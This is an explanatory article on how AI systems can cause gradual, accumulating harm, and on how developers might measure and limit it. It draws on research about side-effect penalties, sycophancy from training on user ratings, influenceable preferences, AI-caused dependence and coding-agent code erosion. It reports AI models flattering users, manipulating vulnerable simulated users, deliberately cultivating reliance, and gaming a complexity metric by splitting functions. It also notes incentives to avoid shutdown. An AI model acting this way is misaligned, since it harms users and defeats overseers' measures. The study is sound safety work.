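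Applying the square-root saving to other harms would be a mistake. The claims worker loses practice every time she delegates, and delegating again never restores it. Her losses resemble the steady leak, so a model of them should start with simple addition and treat recovery as a separate term. Other fields can still follow the same order of work as privacy research. Privacy researchers defined the loss from one query precisely, proved how losses combine, and only then set budgets.

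### Penalising side effects nobody listed

The methods so far require the designer to name the harm in advance. Side-effect penalties aim to discourage unnecessary damage in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for how far the world has moved from a *baseline*, a state that represents what would have happened otherwise:

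reward − β × (deviation from the baseline)

The number β sets how much side effects matter compared with the task.

Their measure of deviation, *relative reachability*, is based on what the agent could still bring about. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, falls as the state takes more steps to reach, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

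(1 / number of states) × Σ max(reachability from baseline − reachability from current state, 0)

Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so it incurs a larger penalty than moving the vase. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

Relative reachability does distinguish those cases, but its penalty shrinks with each vase broken. Suppose a room contains ten vases, each intact or broken, so there are 1,024 possible states. If we ignore how long states take to reach, breaking the first vase makes half of them unreachable and adds a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25 and the tenth adds 0.001. For a system that fails after the tenth loss, the penalty should instead grow with each loss. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people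 value them, which could correct this.

*Attainable utility* uses a set of other goals instead of states. For each goal, it calculates how much reward the agent could earn from the baseline and from the current state, then averages the absolute differences. Because the differences are absolute, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This discourages an agent from acquiring power but may also discourage useful improvements.

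### Which world to compare with

The baseline determines whether these penalties notice gradual damage.

| Baseline | Compares the present with | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes made by others |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own useful work |
| Inaction for one step | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Earlier damage becomes normal |

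Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a conveyor-belt restaurant. A customer is about to eat a dish of sushi, which would make the starting state unreachable. An agent that uses relative reachability with the starting-state baseline takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. An assistant with this baseline might similarly try to stop a worker from dropping a skill she no longer wants.

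Resetting the baseline at every step avoids this, and can still catch a plan split into small pieces. Suppose the world stays the same when the agent does nothing, and V is the worker's skill. The penalty for each step is max(V before − V after, 0), so the penalties add up to at least the total loss of skill. Taking away 20 points over 400 steps therefore brings the same total penalty as taking them away at once. This no longer holds if the designer discounts the penalties, squares them or ignores small ones.

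The sum misses damage that continues without further action. Suppose the agent changes the insurer's software so that new claims go to the assistant automatically. From then on, the worker's skill declines even if the agent does nothing. The baseline declines too, so the penalty is zero every day.

The usual fix is to run two simulations after each action, one from the current state and one from the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped the action. The agent does nothing further in either simulation. Comparing the two should reveal the decline on the day the agent changes the software, provided the model can predict the loss of skill. Krakovna and colleagues also discount the later steps of these simulations, so a slow decline counts for less than a quick one.

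With a stepwise baseline, even an agent that perfectly forecasts the damage from an action has no reason to undo the action afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by going back to close it. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the comparison, so the agent closes the door to avoid a penalty.

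Undoing one's own earlier effects is called *offsetting*, and it is not always desirable. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. An agent penalised for departing from the baseline in which it never acted collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in that baseline. In their tests, several versions of the penalty produced this behaviour, while the stepwise baseline prevented it.

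For the claims worker, good offsetting would be giving her extra practice after months of delegation, while bad offsetting would be teaching her a better method and then confusing her until she was back at her old level. The stepwise baseline encourages neither. The 2020 paper recommends a baseline of inaction from the start, combined with a reward for every state in which the task remains complete, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes its work.

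In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans consider offsetting an unsolved problem. Many tasks have no final state to reward, and an agent that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They also point out that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when an agent is driving a car on a motorway.

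Accumulated damage can make inaction dangerous where it was once safe. An outage that only slowed the worker down in her first week could leave claims unsettled a year later. With a stepwise baseline, taking over still more of her work could then look like the action with the fewest side effects, because earlier delegation has made the alternative so bad.

Evidence that these penalties work comes mainly from small grid worlds. In the hardest test in the 2020 paper, an agent without a penalty caused three side effects per run. The exact method ran out of memory on this test, and an agent using a neural-network approximation still caused about one. Predicting what a year of AI use does to someone's judgement is much harder than predicting the effects of pushing boxes around a grid.

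### The damage has to be measurable

A battery controller can read the charge level at every step, and a data holder can calculate ε from the noise it adds. But the developer of an assistant usually sees conversations, which do not show how well a user would work alone.

Measuring the wrong quantity can make a penalty harmful. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. The system might choose a reaction that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty would not help, since a high enough penalty would make the plant stop operating.

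Measurement errors can accumulate as well. Suppose the worker takes a skill test every week and the result has a standard error of 3 points. A penalty for the net change is fairly safe, because the errors in all but the first and last tests are added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. A penalty that counts declines and ignores gains, as relative reachability does, counts noise as damage. It would record an average loss of about 1.7 points a week, or 85 points over 50 weeks, for a worker whose skill had not changed.

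For harms like lost skill, a developer would therefore do better to base the penalty on the change in results between occasional, careful tests than on estimates of the harm from each conversation. Workers have to take these tests without the assistant, and the assistant should have no influence over the tests' difficulty or marking. Otherwise, it could earn the same reward by making the tests easier as by protecting workers' skills.

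## Training on immediate approval while people change slowly

Tests of unaided skill take time and money, whereas a user can rate a reply within seconds. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to support well-being, notes that developers rely on ratings of single sessions because these are cheap to collect and easy to optimise. They rarely measure longer-term outcomes. This can create a loop:

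1. A user asks for advice and rates the reply at once.
2. Training makes highly rated kinds of reply more common.
3. Over weeks or months the replies change the user, for example by making her more reliant on the assistant.
4. The changed user rates the next replies, and the developer trains on those ratings too.

The user carries the damage state and also supplies the measurements. If her standards fall, the assistant can appear to improve.

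There is evidence for the first half of the loop. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small open model on ratings that people in 75 countries had given in 2023, then asked 530 of those people to compare them with the original. The participants preferred the trained versions. An AI grader scored these versions about half a point higher on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them without good reason. The training also improved replies by making them more specific, which, by the study's estimates, raised the ratings about twice as much as the extra sycophancy did.

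Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked at the third step in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI at all. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with users of the neutral assistant, users of the sycophantic one became more inclined to take their problems to the AI instead of to friends and family (by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). They also rated their real social lives as less satisfying (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people. Yet they consistently rated their conversations with the AI as more helpful. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic assistant after trying all three.

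These effects are small. Neither study trained a new model on ratings from people whom an earlier model had changed, so the last step of the loop is still an inference.

Average ratings can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate the vulnerable ones while treating everyone else properly.

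### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and how fresh its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

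The standard tests looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and launched because of the positive results. The measures in its A/B tests included thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of what the model had trained on, so a good score was poor evidence that training had gone well.

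On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good. Its first statement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted at the time, admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

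The episode supports the first two steps of the loop but provides little evidence for the other two, because the update wasn't available long enough to change people much. OpenAI caught the problem partly because the flattery was so obvious. A milder version might have stayed for months in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used every week.

A team that builds chat characters reached a similar conclusion about thumbs-up data in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026). The team reports that users often skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after a concrete answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups scores long answers higher than useful questions. Users also tend to press it at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thanks and goodbye, which favours flattery. The team stopped training directly on these predictions and now uses them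 only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

### Which version of a person should judge?

Waiting longer before asking for a rating would not fully solve the problem, because a person's standards may have changed by then. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this difficulty, building on earlier work in philosophy and AI.

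In an ordinary Markov decision process, one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her judgement. An action a can change both the state of the world, s, and the person:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with reward R_θ(s, a, s′)

State augmentation can add θ to what the system observes, but someone still has to decide which θ should do the scoring.

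In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores +100. If his current preferences score each step, the total after three steps is +100, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead will convert him. The other obvious choices also go wrong:

| Preferences that score the steps | Similar existing practice | Cost |
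|---|---|---|
| Current, at each step | Recommender systems trained on clicks | Converting Bob pays if the system plans more than two steps ahead |
| Final | Standard training on human ratings | Converting Bob pays even with one step, because the converted Bob scores it |
| Initial | Learning a reward model once, then training on it for long-term reward | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |

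Satisfying a person's initial preferences can even change him so that he no longer holds them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he hates it. A system that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he now values each step as a poet at −10.

The claims worker poses the same problem. Suppose she starts out wanting to stay good at difficult claims, but a year later would rather avoid them. An assistant that serves her current preferences may gain by hastening the change, since she will then be easier to please. One that serves her initial preferences will keep giving her practice she no longer wants, even if she has changed her mind for good reasons.

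Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait raises clicks today but reduces trust later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. They compare eight possible objectives. One allows only policies that every version of the person would find at least as good as having no system, and for Bob the only such policy is to do nothing. All eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical, and a ban on influence would also rule out good teaching and therapy.

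### An adviser whose influence grows with use

Influence can also grow while a person's goals stay the same. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. The state includes ε, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round she does what the adviser recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

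ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here δ, the recovery term, is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly a message builds reliance. The factor 1 − ε slows growth as ε approaches 1.

The adviser chooses between two kinds of message. *Answering* is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. *Cultivating* builds reliance but is slightly less useful, so it costs c in immediate approval. Approval also rises by α for each unit of ε, because people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less. Cultivating is therefore an investment, and it can pay only if the adviser's discount factor γ is above

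γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

In Oberman's main example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, which gives a γ* of about 0.91. Suppose γ is 0.95. Cultivating in the first round lowers approval by 0.1 in that round and raises it by 0.01 in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the discounted gains total 0.097, so the best policy is never to cultivate. With 16 rounds they total 0.102, and cultivating in the first round becomes worthwhile.

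The switch is sharp, but its immediate effect is tiny. In the 16-round session, only the first cultivating message gains the adviser more than it loses, so reliance rises from 0 to 1%. The danger is in long relationships. When there is no end date, the same adviser cultivates for 64 rounds and stops when ε reaches 47%. With γ = 0.99, it stops at about 90%.

The result undermines safety checks done only at launch. A user who ignores the adviser on the first day has an ε of zero, but that does not limit ε later. Checking each message against the current level of influence does not help either, because no message can shift behaviour by more than ε and so every message passes.

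Oberman finds that two other safeguards help. A fixed cap on ε limits how much control the person can lose from then on, and resetting ε often enough removes the incentive to cultivate, as the 15-round session shows. Neither reverses what has already happened. If a cap holds ε at 10% and the adviser recommends the same irreversible mistake every round, the person has a 72% chance of making it within 12 rounds.

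A reset may also be harder than it sounds, because a company that erases the assistant's memory leaves the user's habits in place. Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the chat history after every conversation, and participants still felt increasingly understood over the three weeks. But the other measures of the conversations, such as users' mood afterwards, stayed flat or fell slightly, so the study only weakly supports the assumption that approval rises with reliance.

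The conclusion also depends on how quickly reliance fades. If ε falls by a tenth each round (δ = 0.1), then γ* in the main example is exactly 1 and cultivating is never the better policy. No one has measured δ, η or α for a real assistant. The model describes the best policy for an adviser that seeks approval, and ordinary training may not produce that policy.

Oberman's model leaves out changes in what the person wants, which Carroll and colleagues study. It omits loss of skill, which would make her worse off even with an adviser that never cultivates. The model also assumes that she either follows the advice or ignores it, but she might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and then choose her own route.

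### Rating replies after the consequences

A developer can delay the rating until the evaluator has seen what the advice led to. Waiting for real consequences is slow and may expose people to harm, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. A simulated customer talks to a shopping assistant and chooses a product. A second language model then works out whether the product meets the customer's needs before an evaluator, also a language model, rates the assistant. False claims may still persuade the customer to buy, but they no longer guarantee a good rating, because they don't change whether the product meets the customer's needs.

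Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants on 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and one on ratings with hindsight:

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Customers could hardly tell the two assistants apart immediately after the chat, although one left its customers worse off on average than buying nothing would have.

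This is strong evidence that hindsight corrects false expectations, but much weaker evidence about slow harm, because participants learned the consequence, a single fact, within minutes. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, hindsight training reduced the score only from 0.685 to 0.667. To protect the claims worker, the simulation would have to predict how a year of delegation affects her skill. Hindsight also relies on the person's later judgment, so it would not help Bob, who would approve of his conversion afterward.

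Other methods reward whole conversations, which can catch advice that goes wrong only after several replies. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an assistant on groups of complete conversations with a simulated user and reinforces the replies in conversations that receive higher rewards than others in their group. It also turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. But the simulator stays fixed throughout training, so the simulated user cannot become more dependent from one month to the next.

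Simulated users also differ from real ones. Kirk and colleagues gave a simulator each participant's profile and the four conversations they had just had. The simulator identified the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own scores matched their rankings 69% of the time. When the simulator held the conversations itself, its accuracy fell to 32%, and the conversations developed differently from those with people.

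A longer-term reward can also have the wrong target. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender system that is rewarded when users come back and stay active within a set period. This can discourage clickbait that drives people away. But people also come back to a product because they can no longer manage without it, so the same reward for an assistant could encourage dependence.

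A better simulator for slow harm would model people's reliance and skill as states that change between conversations, at rates taken from studies like the one by Ibrahim and colleagues. Developers could then at least compare two training methods by their predicted effects after a year.

### Can continued retraining keep up?

The case for optimism is that slow harm leaves time to correct mistakes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the underlying argument in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. If conditions change and the system starts to behave badly, developers can retrain it on the new data before losses grow large.

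Suppose ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from one, and T is the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, to stay within a constant times

ρk√T

The loss per decision then shrinks towards zero as T grows. Christiano argues that retraining can produce this result if the objective is good enough, although there is no proof for neural networks. His objective scores each decision by its effect on everything that follows, so it would count the 0.05 points of skill that the worker loses with each claim. With a perfect objective of this kind, many small harms are easier to handle than a single large harm.

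The GPT-4o episode fits this picture well, since OpenAI noticed the fault and reversed it within days. It seems premature to conclude, as one reader's later review of the essay does, that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes case. In *FIGS* (2026), a test with simulated users, three assistants failed between 38% and 72% of the sycophancy scenarios. These rates do not describe ordinary use, but they show that a well-known and reversible fault can persist through more than a year of further development across the industry.

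Harm that takes a long time to appear is harder to limit. The worker hands over ten claims a day, so if the system learns from each claim within a day, k is 10. Taking the constant as 1, the limit falls below the worst possible loss, ρT, after 100 claims, or ten working days. If the effect of a claim becomes visible only after a year, k is in effect 2,500, and reaching that point takes 6.25 million claims, or 2,500 years. Real systems may do much better than this limit suggests. Christiano recognises that feedback on some decisions takes years and proposes judging them by their expected consequences instead. For slow harms, the guarantee then depends on how accurate those forecasts are. If developers retrain on session ratings instead, the results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that each round could make the assistant more sycophantic.

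Irreversible harm can turn a low-stakes situation into a high-stakes one. The size of ρ depends on how much damage has already accumulated, just as one more tonne of phosphorus does far more harm when a lake is close to its critical load. A developer who confirmed at launch that no single decision mattered much would need to check again as the damage grew. Christiano warns that without a good objective, even a low-stakes situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people cannot understand.

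Raters who have changed are a problem for retraining. Christiano's definition requires that AI systems cannot corrupt the training process *quickly*, so they could still corrupt it slowly by changing the raters. If Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, retraining on his new ratings reinforces the change.

It is unclear how far real raters have drifted. Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about their preferences for AI, and 92% agreed that it still applied, even though the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. This is good evidence against a rapid change in what people say they want. It is weaker evidence about how they rate replies, since the same people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic replies.

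Developers could check for drift by having regular users and people who rarely use AI rate the same sample of conversations. If the two groups started out similar and their ratings moved apart over time, developers would have a reason to investigate. Training on the occasional users' ratings instead would be a mistake, because regular users may have learned something the others have not.

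## Testing for harm that no single output shows

Most safety tests of AI systems score one reply at a time and report how often replies are unacceptable. Such tests can lead to *trajectory neglect*, a term Li and colleagues coined in October 2026. It means that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. People make this mistake when they find no unacceptable reply in a sample and conclude that the system is safe for months of use. Testing longer conversations does not prevent the mistake if the evaluator still scores only the final answer.

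Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply may be sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations she accepts and make the alternatives harder for her to consider.

There are three proposed reasons why harm that accumulates gradually gets too little attention. The first is that it is hard to see. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no comparable record. The second is that its cause is hard to establish. A user who grows lonelier while using an assistant may be lonelier because of it, or may use it because she is lonely. The third is that it is hard to measure. Researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of follow-up, and an average can hide a harmed minority.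 *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) adds that some harm falls on people who never use the system, such as a user's friends, so even a good study of users would miss it.

None of this shows that repeated use is harmful in itself. Li and colleagues ask for evidence about sustained use before anyone calls it safe. Claims that it is dangerous should meet the same standard.

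### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published the first large study of how real conversations might weaken people's judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

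| Kind | What could happen | Severe example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user forms false beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | Claude's values replace the user's | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user acts against her own values | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

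A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Other software grouped similar cases and summarised each group, so the researchers could describe patterns without publishing anyone's chats.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

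The rate of moderate or severe cases of any kind varied widely by subject. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and 5% for health, but under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

These figures measure the potential for harm, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice never return to the chat to mention it.

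In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate was below average when users showed signs of regretting actions they had taken, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings can therefore help detect harm that users have noticed, but they are a poor guide to false beliefs that users still hold.

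The rates are uncertain. Over 95% of the model's ratings agreed with human ones, but ratings one level apart, such as "severe" and "moderate", counted as agreement. Small errors also matter a lot when cases are rare. If the process wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The rates may also differ for other companies' assistants and users.

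Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, which is the main limitation of their study for slow harm. They found that reality distortion usually intensified within a conversation, but they could not follow a user from one conversation to the next.

### How many conversations an evaluator has to read

If a fraction p of conversations contain a problem, the chance of finding at least one case in n randomly chosen conversations is

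1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.076% of conversations contain a case, an evaluator needs to read about 3,900 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An evaluator who reads 500 has a 68% chance of seeing none. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled between two versions of a model, at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 31,000 conversations from each version.

By the same formula, a single user who has ten conversations a day, or 3,650 in a year, would have a 94% chance of at least one severe case that year.

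That calculation wrongly assumes that every conversation carries the same risk, independent of the others. People who mostly write software face much less risk than people who mostly discuss their relationships, and Sharma and colleagues found higher rates among users who seemed vulnerable or dependent. One case can also make the next more likely, because a user who comes away with a false belief may bring it to her next conversation.

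Suppose, for illustration, that all the severe cases occur among 5% of users and everyone has ten conversations a day. The average rate is still 0.076%, but only about 5% of users have a severe case in a year, and those users have about 55 each. The 94% figure greatly understates the harm to them and overstates it for everyone else.

Clustering also weakens a sample drawn from too few people. In the same illustration, an evaluator who reads 100 conversations from each of 40 users has about an 80% chance of seeing a case, compared with 95% for 4,000 conversations that each come from a different user.

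No sample is large enough if every reply is acceptable and the damage is in the user, as with the claims worker's lost skill.

### Simulated conversations

Evaluators can test for change over time by scripting long conversations. Li and colleagues suggest varying the order in which a user reveals things, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and whether the user disagrees. Evaluators could then check whether the assistant grows more certain about an unsettled question, or brings a fear the user once mentioned into an unrelated conversation. Such tests are quick and repeatable, and they can show how an assistant behaves but not how it affects people, because a simulated user's distress or dependence is only text.

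A simulation can also have many turns and still test only a single output. Sharma and colleagues generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. For each, they sampled 32 possible next replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and picked those that a preference model scored highest. This kind of model supplies the reward in training on human ratings. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the share of disempowering replies much. This is useful evidence about the reward, but only the last reply varied, so the test could not show whether a series of highly scored replies would harm a user.

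### Trials that follow people for weeks

A randomised trial can measure changes in people directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

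None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavier use may have been a symptom rather than a cause.

Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one changes people. The loneliest participants were less lonely at the end, and the most sociable were less sociable. Fang and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. A control group without a chatbot would have shown how much change to expect anyway.

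The trial could also have missed small effects. With about 327 people using each mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues reported slightly smaller effects from a sycophantic assistant after three weeks, at 0.19 for where people turned for advice and 0.20 for satisfaction with their social lives. The four-week trial could have missed effects of that size, so its lack of a significant result does not contradict their findings.

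*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot with people who played word games, both for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14, but the difference was gone by day 21, so a two-week trial would not have shown that it was temporary.

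To show that harm accumulates, researchers have to show that an effect grows. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood by the AI, but their shift towards asking it for advice appeared early and then persisted. That shift resembles the claims worker's plateau more than a steady rise, although three weeks is a short time for telling the two apart.

When an effect builds slowly, a trial's length matters more than its size. Suppose an assistant worsens some outcome, such as unaided skill, by 0.01 standard deviations a week. After four weeks the difference is 0.04, and a trial would need about 9,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. After a year the difference is 0.52, and 58 people per group would be enough.

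### Coding agents that inherit their own work

Long tests are much easier when the damage accumulates in a computer program. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software by itself, leaves code that it has to build on in its next task. Researchers can copy that code, measure it and rerun the same task from a different starting point, none of which is possible with a person.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent has to extend its own earlier code to meet a new requirement, without any memory of the previous conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, then adds other languages and more complex searches. An agent that writes its first version for Python alone has to redo much of the work later.

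They track damage with a measure called *erosion*, which is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

erosion = Σ c√n over functions with c above 10 / Σ c√n over all functions

Here n is the number of lines in a function and c is the number of independent paths through it.

The best of 15 models, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is strict because each checkpoint includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later checkpoint. Without the earlier tests, the figure rises to 28.1%.

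Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the histories of 473 open-source projects. It rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' runs. That ratio is rough because an agent's step is adding a feature, while a project's step is the change between two sampled versions, and these are different amounts of work. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which agents would redo a project's past changes and researchers would compare how fast problems grow in the two versions.

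Telling agents to avoid bad habits improved their initial code, but the code generally still deteriorated. With such instructions, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, while the share of checkpoints it passed fell to 9.2%.

Complicated code is harmful only if it makes later work worse. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents' changes do this, using 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. They ran each later task twice with the same agent and tests, starting once from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own. This let them compare the same agent with and without the accumulated damage, which a study of people can never do with the same individual.

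Over 1,996 pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass. Two thirds of the agents' starting points already failed some earlier test, and from these, agents ended with every test passing only 1.9% of the time. When the inherited code passed every earlier test and had not already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared (+2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1). Over two or three changes, the harm came mainly from mistakes that agents carried forward, and a check after each change could catch many of them. Poor code structure might still matter over hundreds of changes.

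Erosion itself has turned out to be easy to reduce. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, had a tool list overly complex functions after each change and ask the agent to simplify them. They tested four newer models on SlopCodeBench. For one of them, GPT-6 Luna, erosion fell from 0.70 with a general reminder to almost zero with the list. The share of hidden tests that the code passed did not change detectably for any model, and was already close to the maximum. (This is a more lenient score than the 14.8%.)

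But an agent can lower its erosion score by cutting a long function into pieces. For three of the models, when the researchers merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, only 8–18% of the improvement remained. The number of branches did fall by 14–21%, so the agents also simplified some of the logic. A measure becomes less trustworthy once a system is optimizing for it, as with the battery controller that scored better while doing more damage.

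Some accumulated harms do not affect test results. Developers often keep a file of standing instructions for their coding agents, and the instructions go out of date. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents almost always followed an outdated test command. This created extra work, but they recovered and completed the task. They mentioned the source of the outdated path in only 2 of 133 runs. Because the tasks succeeded, nobody had an obvious reason to correct the file.

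### Control charts for small, lasting shifts

A developer who measures the same thing every week needs a rule for deciding when a small change is real. The simplest control chart raises an alarm when one result is more than three standard deviations from the normal level. It uses only the latest result, so it can miss a long run of slightly bad weeks.

A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

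S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The sum S starts at zero. The number z(t) is how many standard deviations the latest result lies above its normal level, and k is an allowance, usually 0.5, that keeps ordinary variation from building up in S. The chart signals when S exceeds a limit h, often 5. A second sum detects decreases in the same way. The equation works like the one for the claims worker's lost skill, with z as the increment, k as the recovery and h as the threshold.

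If the level rises by one standard deviation, each result adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to S on average, so S reaches 5 after about ten results.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average results until alarm, cumulative sum | Three-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
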